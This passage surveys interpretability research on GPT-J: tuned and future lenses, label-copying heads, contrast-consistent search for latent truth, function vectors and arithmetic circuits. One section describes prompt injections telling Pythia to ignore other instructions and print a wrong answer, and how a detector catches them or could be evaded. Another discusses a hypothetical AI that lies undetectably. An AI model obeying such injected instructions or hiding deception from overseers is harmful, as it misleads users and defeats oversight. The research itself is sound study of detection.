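the tuned lens turns $(1,3)$ into $(3,1)$ and reads "mat".

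To find the real matrices, Belrose and colleagues started each $A_l$ as the identity and each $b_l$ as zero, which is the plain logit lens, and adjusted them by gradient descent. They minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final probabilities $p$ and the lens's probabilities $q$,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p_w \log_2 \frac{p_w}{q_w},$$

which is zero when the two agree. If the model finally gives "mat" 0.8 and "the" 0.2, a lens that gives each 0.5 has a divergence of 0.28 bits. The lens trains on the model's own output and not on the correct next word, so it has no incentive to learn anything that the model hasn't learned.

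The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer of GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model tested, and of the Pythia models. Its results also varied less from model to model. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on eight professional graphics cards. Each translator for GPT-NeoX-20B has about 38 million parameters, while training a new unembedding for each layer would require about 300 million per layer.

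A lens can predict the model's output well by using information in the activations that the model ignores. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that mattered most to the tuned lens and erased them from the model's activations. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence for the method, though it comes from a model about a fiftieth the size of GPT-NeoX-20B.

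### Several tokens ahead

Both lenses decode the next token. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single vector in GPT-J also contains information about later tokens. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The vector at "in" is used to predict "New", but it might already contain information about "York".

They tried several ways of getting the second token out:

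- A linear map takes the vector at "in" and predicts either the second token directly or GPT-J's final state one position later.
- In a transplant, the researchers run GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as a request to tell them more about something, and replace the vector at its last token with the one from "in". If the vector contains enough information, GPT-J should go on to write about New York.
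- The most successful version replaces the words of that unrelated prompt with ten vectors found by gradient descent, which bring out as much of the original continuation as possible. GPT-J's weights stay fixed.

The tests used 1,000 positions in texts from the Pile. With vectors from layer 14, the linear maps predicted the second token correctly about a quarter of the time, the fixed prompts about a fifth of the time, and the learned prompt more than 48% of the time. A baseline that guesses each token from the one before, using counts from 900,000 Pile documents, was right 20.1% of the time. The learned prompt was right 95% of the time when GPT-J was more than 90% confident, but 26% of the time when GPT-J was less than 30% confident.

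Accuracy for the token after next peaked at layer 14, the middle of the model, while accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. GPT-J may have to drop information about later tokens as it finalizes its prediction of the next one.

The 48% figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are probably the more predictable parts of a text. When the model with the transplanted vector has to predict "York", it is also given the correct word "New", which the linear maps never receive. GPT-J can often predict what follows "New" without any transplanted vector, and it is probably better at this than a table of word pairs. The 20.1% baseline may therefore understate how much of the success does not depend on the vector.

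The technique can still show how a prediction develops. For "Marty McFly from", the vectors at "from" in the early layers led to places such as Australia and Boston. Signs of a film appeared from around layer 6, and by layer 25 the vector produced "Back to the Future". The Jacobian lens also goes beyond the next token by finding internal patterns that make particular words more likely later in the text (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, *Xeno-Interpretability*, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used it in 2026 to study verbalizable representations.

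### When the examples in the prompt are wrong

For safety, middle-layer readings are most useful when they disagree with the output. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) deliberately produced such disagreements in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models a series of labeled examples followed by a new case to classify, such as whether a sentence about finance was positive or negative. In the misleading prompts, every example had the wrong label and the errors were consistent, so all positive sentences might be labeled "negative".

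They tested 11 models: GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-2 XL, four Pythia models, Llama 2 7B, and versions of the first three further trained to follow instructions. The tasks came from 14 datasets, with up to 40 examples per prompt. With 40 wrong examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower than with 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples implied, which shows that it was copying the errors and not just making more mistakes.

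Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens after every layer. In GPT-J's early layers, correct and incorrect examples gave similar results. For all but two datasets, the results diverged between layers 13 and 14. From there, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. With incorrect examples, stopping at layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole model on all but one dataset. The researchers call this "overthinking". It appeared in the other models too, including the instruction-tuned ones.

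They switched off parts of the later layers to find out which components were responsible. The table gives the average percentage accuracy with wrong examples; the standard error is about 1.5 points.

| Model | Full model | Late layers off | Only late attention off | Only late MLPs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

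In GPT-J, switching off the late attention heads had almost the same effect as switching off the late layers altogether, and it reduced performance by only about one point when the examples were correct. The effect is much weaker in the other two models, and GPT-NeoX-20B's gain of 0.9 points is smaller than the standard error, so GPT-J supports the account best.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to a few heads that attend to earlier examples of the same kind and copy their labels. In a toy task where every vegetable has the label "sport", such a head attends to the word "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" when the model reaches "beet". They picked the five heads in GPT-J that did this most strongly in the toy task, about 1% of all its heads, and set their outputs to zero. Although the heads were chosen on the toy task, removing them shrank the gap between correct and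 incorrect prompts on the 14 real datasets by 38.9% on average. Removing five random heads had little effect.

These results fit those of Hernandez and colleagues, who repeatedly told GPT-J that the capital of England was Oslo and could often still read "London" from the vector at "England". But "overthinking" implies that the late layers make a mistake, which is debatable. Someone who supplies 40 examples with swapped labels may want the model to swap them too. Halawi and colleagues considered whether GPT-J just learns the new labelling. They found that the middle layers beat chance on film reviews when the labels were "positive" and "negative" but not when they were "A" and "B", so the ordinary meaning of the labels affects the result. This explains where the middle-layer answer comes from, but it doesn't show which answer the user wanted. The middle-layer accuracy of 47.7% is also well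 below the 65.5% GPT-J reaches with correct examples.

### Spotting a hijacked prompt

If misleading text changes how a prediction develops through the layers, that change might reveal an attack. Belrose and colleagues tested this on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model has to process. They gave Pythia 12B nine sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without an added line telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the probability of every possible answer at every layer. They fitted a standard outlier detector to the records from normal prompts only, then tested it on a mix of normal and injected prompts.

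The table shows how often the detector rated an attacked prompt as more unusual than a normal one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The baseline measures how far the activations of one middle layer lie from their usual range, without using predictions.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-no questions) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
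| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| MC-TACO (how long events take) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens detected the injected prompts perfectly or almost perfectly on five of the nine tasks, but it beat the simpler baseline on only one. Reading activations therefore helped detect these attacks, but decoding the activations into predictions usually added nothing. The attack was also easy to catch because every injected prompt contained nearly the same conspicuous sentence. An attacker who knew about the detector would write something less unusual.

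### Looking for truth without labels

Of all the research on GPT-J's internals, the search for a representation of truth is the most closely related to alignment. Researchers who edit or trace facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower already know the right answer, but alignment has to deal with cases in which nobody can check what a model says. A model trained by rewarding answers that look right to people may learn to give convincing false answers, even if its activations distinguish true from false. Reading that distinction from the activations might help when supervisors can't tell which answers are true.

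*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this case with a hypothetical AI trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying. The AI tells a lie that no opponent could detect but still represents it internally as a lie. Christiano and colleagues had already described the general problem as "eliciting latent knowledge" and treated it as a theoretical question about the worst case. Burns and colleagues tried to make practical progress on it with existing models.

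A probe for truth normally needs examples that people have labelled true or false, but people can't label examples when nobody knows the answer. Burns and colleagues used a logical constraint instead of labels. If the question "Are cats mammals?" is written out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", exactly one of the two texts is true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that fits this constraint across many such pairs.

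The two texts also differ in a trivial way, because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that merely recognised the last word would behave with perfect consistency. To prevent this, CCS takes the average activation vector of all the "Yes" texts and subtracts it from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts. For a normalised vector $\phi$, the probe then computes a probability that the text is true,

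$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta\cdot\phi + b)}},$$

where the direction $\theta$ and the number $b$ are all it has to learn. Call the results for the two texts $p^+$ and $p^-$.

Since one text is the negation of the other, their probabilities should add up to one. The squared deviation from this rule is the consistency loss:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2.$$

A probe could satisfy this by answering 0.5 to everything. So CCS adds a second demand, that one of the two texts be definitely false, which means that the smaller probability should be zero:

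$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The total loss is the sum of the two, averaged over all questions. For the question about cats, some possible results are:

| $p^+$ ("Yes") | $p^-$ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

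Both terms are squares, so the total is zero only if the smaller probability is 0 and the two probabilities add up to 1. Only the last two rows meet both conditions. A probe that can't tell the texts apart has to give them the same probability, and its lowest possible loss is 0.2, when both probabilities are 0.4. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the probe to give one text a high probability and the other a low one. To answer a question, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. In the first row this gives 0.85, or "Yes".

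The last two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so the method separates the texts into two groups without showing which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues suggest taking one statement from each group and joining them with "and". The combined statement must be false, so the group it falls into is the false one. In their experiments, however, they used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

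### Results on six models

The tests used ten datasets of two-choice questions on subjects such as film reviews, news topics and common sense. GPT-J was the only GPT-style model of the six tested. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50. "Own answers" are the models' normal outputs, adjusted so that each model chooses both options equally often. The supervised probe learned from correct labels and serves as an upper bound.

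| Model | Own answers | CCS | Direction of greatest variation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Average without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the average because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS used no labels and had no access to the outputs, yet it beat them by four points. CCS also depended less on the wording of the question. For GPT-J, the typical variation between wordings fell from 5.2 points to 2.5.

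GPT-J nevertheless had the lowest CCS accuracy of the six. Without the adjustment, its own answers were right only 53.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. The supervised probe reached 78.1%, so GPT-J's activations contain much more information about the answers, but CCS recovered less than half of the probe's advantage over chance. Choosing the better of two labellings also helps CCS most when it performs poorly, because a direction that gets 42% of answers right is scored as 58%.

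Burns and colleagues tested whether CCS still works when a model's output is false by putting absurd questions and answers before the real question, such as one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. GPT-J's own answers improved from 56.0% to 59.2%, so its results don't show whether CCS resists misleading prompts. The UnifiedQA result is also hard to interpret, because correct questions and answers in the same position had a similar effect. The absurd text may have lowered the model's accuracy without making it imitate falsehoods. Burns and colleagues did not test any model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

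### Why a consistent feature need not be truth

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues object that methods such as CCS may find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations and not what the model knows. The loss function itself shows how this can happen. Suppose that some of the questions mention a person called Smith. Let $s_i$ be 1 if question $i$ mentions Smith and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with

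$$p_i^+ = s_i, \qquad p_i^- = 1 - s_i.$$

The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. The probe assigns "Yes" to every question about Smith and "No" to every other question. The same construction works for any property that a question either has or lacks. Truth is one such property, and the loss does not favor it over the others.

CCS can find a probe of this kind only if the activations represent the unwanted property in the right form. Because the probe is linear, some direction must separate "mentions Smith and ends in Yes" from "mentions Smith and ends in No", and do the reverse for the other questions. Whether CCS finds truth then depends on which suitable feature is most prominent. Burns and colleagues' results with a simpler method support this reading. They took the difference between the two vectors of each pair and used the direction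 in which these differences varied most, with no loss function. This gave 60.8% on GPT-J, against 61.7% for CCS. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a prominent feature in language models. The figures fit the objection equally well, because a method that picks out the most prominent feature will find truth only in datasets where truth is the most prominent.

Burns and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. A probe that relied on a quirk of one dataset should fail on others, but theirs mostly still worked. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. This result answers the example about Smith well, but it does less to rule out features that many datasets share, such as whether an answer sounds plausible.

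Burns and colleagues also propose adding more rules of logic, such as that "A and B" should be true only if A and B both are. This would rule out most accidental properties, such as mentioning Smith, because they don't obey these rules. But a coherent set of false beliefs obeys them as well as a true one does. A model that has read a great deal of human writing may represent what most people would say about a question. In ordinary tests that answer is nearly always true, but Burns and colleagues wanted the method for questions that people get wrong. This seems to be the most serious difficulty, and even perfect accuracy on questions with known answers wouldn't remove it.

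Labelled examples can help select the right feature, and the supervised probe on GPT-J did much better than CCS. But labelling requires people who know the answers, and the probe may not keep tracking truth on questions where they don't. Accuracy is also a weak test of any probe. Halawi and colleagues point out that with thousands of coordinates to choose from, a probe may succeed at an easy classification whether or not the model uses the information. They regard the logit lens as better evidence in this respect because it reads the activations along directions that the model later uses to produce its output.

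The dependence on human judgement remained in 2026. Pierucci and colleagues list truth and falsity among the properties that researchers look for inside models, and note that probes for such properties require labels. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from finding that a network contains some information. They say that testing only a model's outputs may miss deceptive behaviour, but that it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are good enough to catch it.

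GPT-J let researchers outside the large laboratories work on this problem early. Burns and colleagues were at Berkeley and Peking University, Halawi's group was at Berkeley, and Pal's was at Northeastern University and the University of Massachusetts. Most of Belrose's group belonged to EleutherAI. CCS needs only the third level of access, reading activations. The tuned lens needs that and the unembedding matrix. Transplanting vectors and switching off heads require the fourth level. For the work on truth, GPT-J's small size was a greater obstacle than access, because a model that answers yes-no questions barely better than chance has little knowledge to detect in its activations.

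## How GPT-J infers a task from examples and adds numbers

Halawi and colleagues found that GPT-J copies wrong labels from the examples in its prompt, partly through a handful of attention heads. GPT-J can also infer a task from correct examples. If a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small" and then ends with "early", GPT-J can answer "late", although nothing in the prompt names the task. To do this, the model has to infer how the words in each pair are related and apply that relation to a new word. Adding two numbers also takes a procedure rather than recall of a single fact, and researchers have tried to reconstruct both procedures from GPT-J's activations.

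### A vector for "give the opposite"

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where GPT-J represents the task itself. In a crude first test, they ran GPT-J on prompts that contained pairs of opposites and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. They then gave the model a new word with no examples and added this average to the residual stream. GPT-J produced the right opposite 24.3% of the time.

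The stream after layer 12 also contains much that has nothing to do with opposites. To isolate the task, the researchers turned to the attention heads, which are the only components that move information from the examples to the last token. Their procedure is a form of activation patching:

1. Run GPT-J on 100 prompts with ten correct examples each, and average every head's output at the last token. Call the average $\bar a_j^t$ for head $j$ and task $t$.
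2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small". The pairs no longer show a consistent task, and the right answer $y$ to the final word becomes less likely.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and measure how far the right answer recovers:

$$\text{effect}_j = P(y \mid a_j := \bar a_j^t) - P(y).$$

4. Average the effect over many shuffled prompts and 18 tasks, and rank all 448 heads in GPT-J by the result.
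5. Add up the average outputs of the ten highest-ranked heads, the set $A$, for the task in question:

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar a_j^t.$$

Suppose GPT-J gives "late" a 4% probability after a shuffled prompt ending in "early", and restoring one head's average output raises that to 10%. The head's effect on that prompt is 6 percentage points.

The sum $v_t$ is the function vector. The ten heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. The heads are mostly in the early and middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Todd and colleagues stopped at ten because adding more heads made little difference for most tasks.

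They added the vector to the stream at the last token after layer 9, a third of the way through the model. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J then gave the right opposite 48.2% of the time, twice as often as with the crude average. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over six tasks: opposites, capital letters, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled examples | No examples |
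|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-J with one layer's average state | 79.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J with function vector | 90.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 32.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B with function vector | 90.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama 2 70B with function vector | 96.5 | 83.8 |

The column without examples is the harder test, because shuffled examples still show what kind of answer the prompt needs, such as a capital city, and the models can sometimes guess the task from them. The figures, including GPT-J's 57.5%, are shares of only the words that the model got right when it had ten correct examples. The results hardly changed when the researchers included the other words.

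Scores varied widely between tasks. With the vector and no examples, GPT-J scored 83.2% on capital cities but only 19.7% on past tenses. It averaged 46.1% on 34 further tasks, and for a few, including synonyms and the sport an athlete plays, the vector had little effect.

For GPT-NeoX-20B, the researchers repeated the procedure with 50 heads and added the vector after layer 15. The results almost match GPT-J's, although the model is three times as large. Llama 2 70B did much better, with 100 heads and the vector added after layer 26. The method therefore works on models from two developers, including one more than ten times GPT-J's size.

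### What the vector contains

One might suspect that the vector simply moves each word a fixed distance towards its opposite. Opposites make this easy to rule out. Let $w$ be the vector for "hot" and $w'$ the vector for "cold", and suppose that adding $v$ turns each word into its opposite. Then

$$w + v = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + v = w.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $w + 2v = w$, so $v = 0$ and the two words would be identical. Yet a single function vector can get GPT-J from either word to the other, because the later layers are nonlinear and can respond differently to the same addition when the word is different. Todd and colleagues also found that adding the vector in the last layers had almost no effect, so it seems to trigger a computation in the layers that follow.

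When the antonym vector is passed through the unembedding, as in the logit lens, it gives "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". These words suggest reversal, but they don't account for what the vector does. The researchers built another vector that favoured the same 100 top tokens in the same proportions, and it gave the right opposite only 4.8% of the time. A vector that matched all 50,000 or so tokens reached 39.6%, which was still below the original.

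The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When a prompt used the phrase "can be understood as a synonym for" after a word, GPT-J gave an antonym within the next five tokens in 2.4% of cases. Adding the vector raised this to 52.7%. The vector thus overrode the request for a synonym, and a person who read only the prompt would see no reason for the answer. Todd and colleagues hoped that this kind of knowledge would make models easier to audit and control, but warned that someone could use it to inject harmful behaviour.

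Some vectors even combine by addition. Given a list of countries, GPT-J can copy the first, copy the last or name the capital of the first. The researchers built a vector for the capital of the last country from these three tasks:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{copy last}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{copy first}}.$$

The function vector made by arithmetic was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-J with ten examples and 15% for a function vector extracted directly. The same arithmetic mostly failed when the task was to translate the last word (6% right) or give its opposite (7%), so it isn't a general way to build vectors for new tasks.

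Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently reached a similar conclusion, that the model compresses the examples into one vector, which then steers how it handles the new input. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) describes their method, which averages the last token's state over many prompts with examples and substitutes this average for the last token's state in a prompt without examples. The method uses whichever layer gives the highest accuracy. Todd and colleagues started with a similar crude average and improved on it, but they added their vector to the existing state instead of replacing the state. The two groups used different models and tasks, so their accuracies don't show which method is better.

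How such vectors form is still poorly understood, according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. Researchers still use function vectors in newer work. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, uses them to test how well language models handle negated sentences they have not seen before.

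### Where GPT-J does arithmetic

A function vector starts a procedure but reveals little about its steps. Addition is better for studying those steps because the inputs and the right answer are exact. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) traced arithmetic through GPT-J with questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?" The questions covered all four basic operations and used numbers up to 300, and each came after two worked examples.

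They used activation patching on pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers, transferring the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time. The components with a large effect were the first MLP at the positions of the numbers and, at the last token, attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20.

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether components matter because they carry the numbers in the question or because they carry the result. They used pairs of questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of attention kept its pattern, still peaking at layer 13, which suggests that attention carries the numbers. The effect of the later MLPs fell sharply. The MLPs' effect had been largest in layers 19 and 20 when the results differed, but it was largest in layers 14 to 18 when the results were equal. The researchers concluded that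 attention brings the numbers to the last token and the MLPs turn them into a result.

The same pattern appeared in Pythia 2.8B, Meta's LLAMA 7B and a version of LLAMA trained further on arithmetic. The experiment shows where the calculation happens, but not what the MLPs do with the numbers.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposed an explanation of how GPT-J adds numbers. The researchers ran the model on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into repeating waves, to the residual stream after the first layer. The stream varied with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The period-10 part is the same for numbers with the same last digit, and the period-2 part separates odd numbers from even ones. The researchers also included a period of 100, which showed up strongly and suits a decimal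 number system. For numbers below 100, the stream also had a part that increased roughly linearly with the number.

A shape that goes round in circles while it rises is a helix, like a spiral staircase. GPT-J's version has four circles and one rising line. For the vector $h_a$ at a number $a$, the model is

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T,$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right],$$

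where $B(a)$ has nine entries and the matrix $C$, which is the same for every number, places them in GPT-J's 4,096 coordinates.

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on very small transformers. On the circle with period 10, for example, each unit is 36 degrees. To add 27 and 38, we start with 27, which is at 252 degrees after two full turns, like other numbers ending in 7. The number 38 is at 288 degrees. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. Numbers ending in 5 are at 180 degrees, which matches the correct sum, 65.

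GPT-J stores coordinates instead of angles, so it would need something like the standard identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For 252 and 288 degrees this gives

$$(-0.309)(0.309) - (-0.951)(-0.951) = -1,$$

which is the cosine of 180 degrees. The circle with period 100 gives 97.2 + 136.8 = 234 degrees, the place for 65. It can't tell 65 from 165, since both stand at the same angle, so the model needs the rising line or some other signal for that.

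Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J adds with circles as well as a line because the circles protect against small errors. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.997$), but when they added along it, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, so a small error there doesn't change the answer.

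The proposed steps in GPT-J agree well with what Stolfo and colleagues had found:

1. The stream at each of the two numbers represents that number as a helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

### The patching evidence and its gaps

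Almost any smooth pattern fits some formula, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They changed the first number in a problem such as 27 + 38, then patched the original number's vector back in, which raised the logit of the original answer. They then repeated the patch with the vector that the helix formula predicts. If the formula captures what GPT-J uses, the logit should rise almost as much.

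The table gives the largest rise at any layer. The "nine main directions" comparison keeps the nine directions in which the number vectors vary most, and the polynomial has as many terms as the helix.

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
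| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real vector and does better than the nine main directions. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. Removing the helix's directions from the stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. The helix also does better than the nine main directions on subtraction and on finding the remainder after dividing by 2, but worse on the other three tasks. Solving $x - a = 0$ requires only repeating $a$, yet the helix recovers only about two thirds of the effect on that task, so GPT-J's representation of numbers probably includes something the formula misses.

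The evidence for the later steps is good but incomplete. At the last token, a nine-entry helix for the sum approximated the residual stream better at some layers than the 27 main directions did. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect, and most of those 20 fitted a role in the proposed explanation. A neuron is one of the 16,384 intermediate numbers in an MLP layer. The researchers described the inputs of 4,587 neurons as sums of cosines, and the neurons retained about three quarters of their performance when these descriptions replaced the real inputs.

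The most serious gap is in the third step. The identity above multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where GPT-J does this. They show that GPT-J starts with helices for 27 and 38 and produces a helix for 65, but the rotation in between is a hypothesis. The method also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well, although that model adds far more accurately. Some of the supporting analysis is also fragile. The period of 2 appeared in the Fourier transform of the numbers from 0 to 360 but disappeared when the range included 361. Their later experiments gave better evidence that GPT-J uses this period.

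The account helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. The model got 19.5% of the sums wrong, and when it gave a wrong number, that number was exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. The researchers found that the final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so if 65, the correct answer to 27 + 38, has a high score, 55 and 75 do too. The logits are also slightly higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why 55 is the more common mistake. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common among sums that require carrying, which suggests that a failure to carry was not the cause.

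### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules, each in a single MLP neuron, rather than with a general method or a memorised table of answers. In their account, the right answer is the one that gets the most support from these rules. They studied Llama 3 8B in detail and repeated the main experiments on GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 70B.

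Their example is 226 − 68, which is 158. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is highly active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a number's remainder, such as whether the first number is even, to a pattern of digits, such as a 5 in the middle of the result, or to two identical numbers. Each rule is nearly useless alone, but combining them can identify the answer. Only 158, 168 and 178 lie in the range and end in 8, and of these only 158 has 5 as its middle digit.

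Llama 3 8B's middle and late MLPs could do arithmetic with about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and compared the plot with a list of possible rules. They counted a rule as a match if it applied to at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. Of the important neurons, 91% matched at least one rule. The list included ranges of several lengths and remainders for eleven divisors, and such a long list makes a match easier to find.

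The researchers got stronger evidence by switching neurons off. They first switched off all the neurons for one type of rule and tested problems the model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, a larger drop than on other problems. They then chose which neurons to switch off for each problem, based on the rules that should apply to it. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. The same was true in GPT-J, though the effect was stronger in Llama 3 70B.

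GPT-J performed poorly in this study. It got 23% of additions right, compared with 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments. The numbers went up to 300 instead of 99, and the prompts lacked the instruction to output only a number, which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found to help considerably. Both teams analysed mainly the problems that the model solved, so the evidence for heuristics in GPT-J comes from the minority of harder sums that it got right. (GPT-J's accuracy also depends on how common the numbers are in the Pile.)

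The researchers also tracked the rules through Pythia 6.9B's training, using its public checkpoints. The rules developed gradually and already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good results. The researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the rules replaced.

### Whether both accounts can be right

The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest, because a neuron that reads a helix can look like a narrow rule. Suppose that a neuron's input is

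$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(a+b-5)}{10}\right).$$

A cosine with period 10 that peaks at 5 is 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and negative when it ends in 8, 9, 0, 1 or 2. A neuron that passes on only the high values behaves like the rule "the result ends in 5". A period of 2 gives a rule about even numbers, and a long period gives one about ranges. Nikankin and colleagues describe Fourier features as a partial view of the mechanism and say that some heuristics rely on them. The two studies also agree on location, since Nikankin and colleagues could first read GPT-J's correct answer from the last token at layer 17, within the range where Kantamneni and Tegmark think the MLPs build the sum.

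The Clock and bag-of-heuristics accounts differ on whether GPT-J works out the sum before it chooses an answer. For 27 + 38, the Clock account holds that the middle MLPs produce a single representation of 65, which later neurons read. A bag of heuristics doesn't need that step, because neurons can respond directly to patterns in 27 and 38 and each add some support for 65. The helix for the sum found at the last token favours the Clock account, but any mechanism that gets the right answer will leave some trace of the sum there.

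The fact that the teams singled out different neurons also doesn't prove that they found different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits, or minimal sets of connected components, from small Pythia models that were copying a sequence of tokens. The circuits varied in structure with how common the tokens were, yet they performed the same computation and were largely interchangeable. The study didn't cover arithmetic, but circuits that differ in structure could share a mechanism there too.

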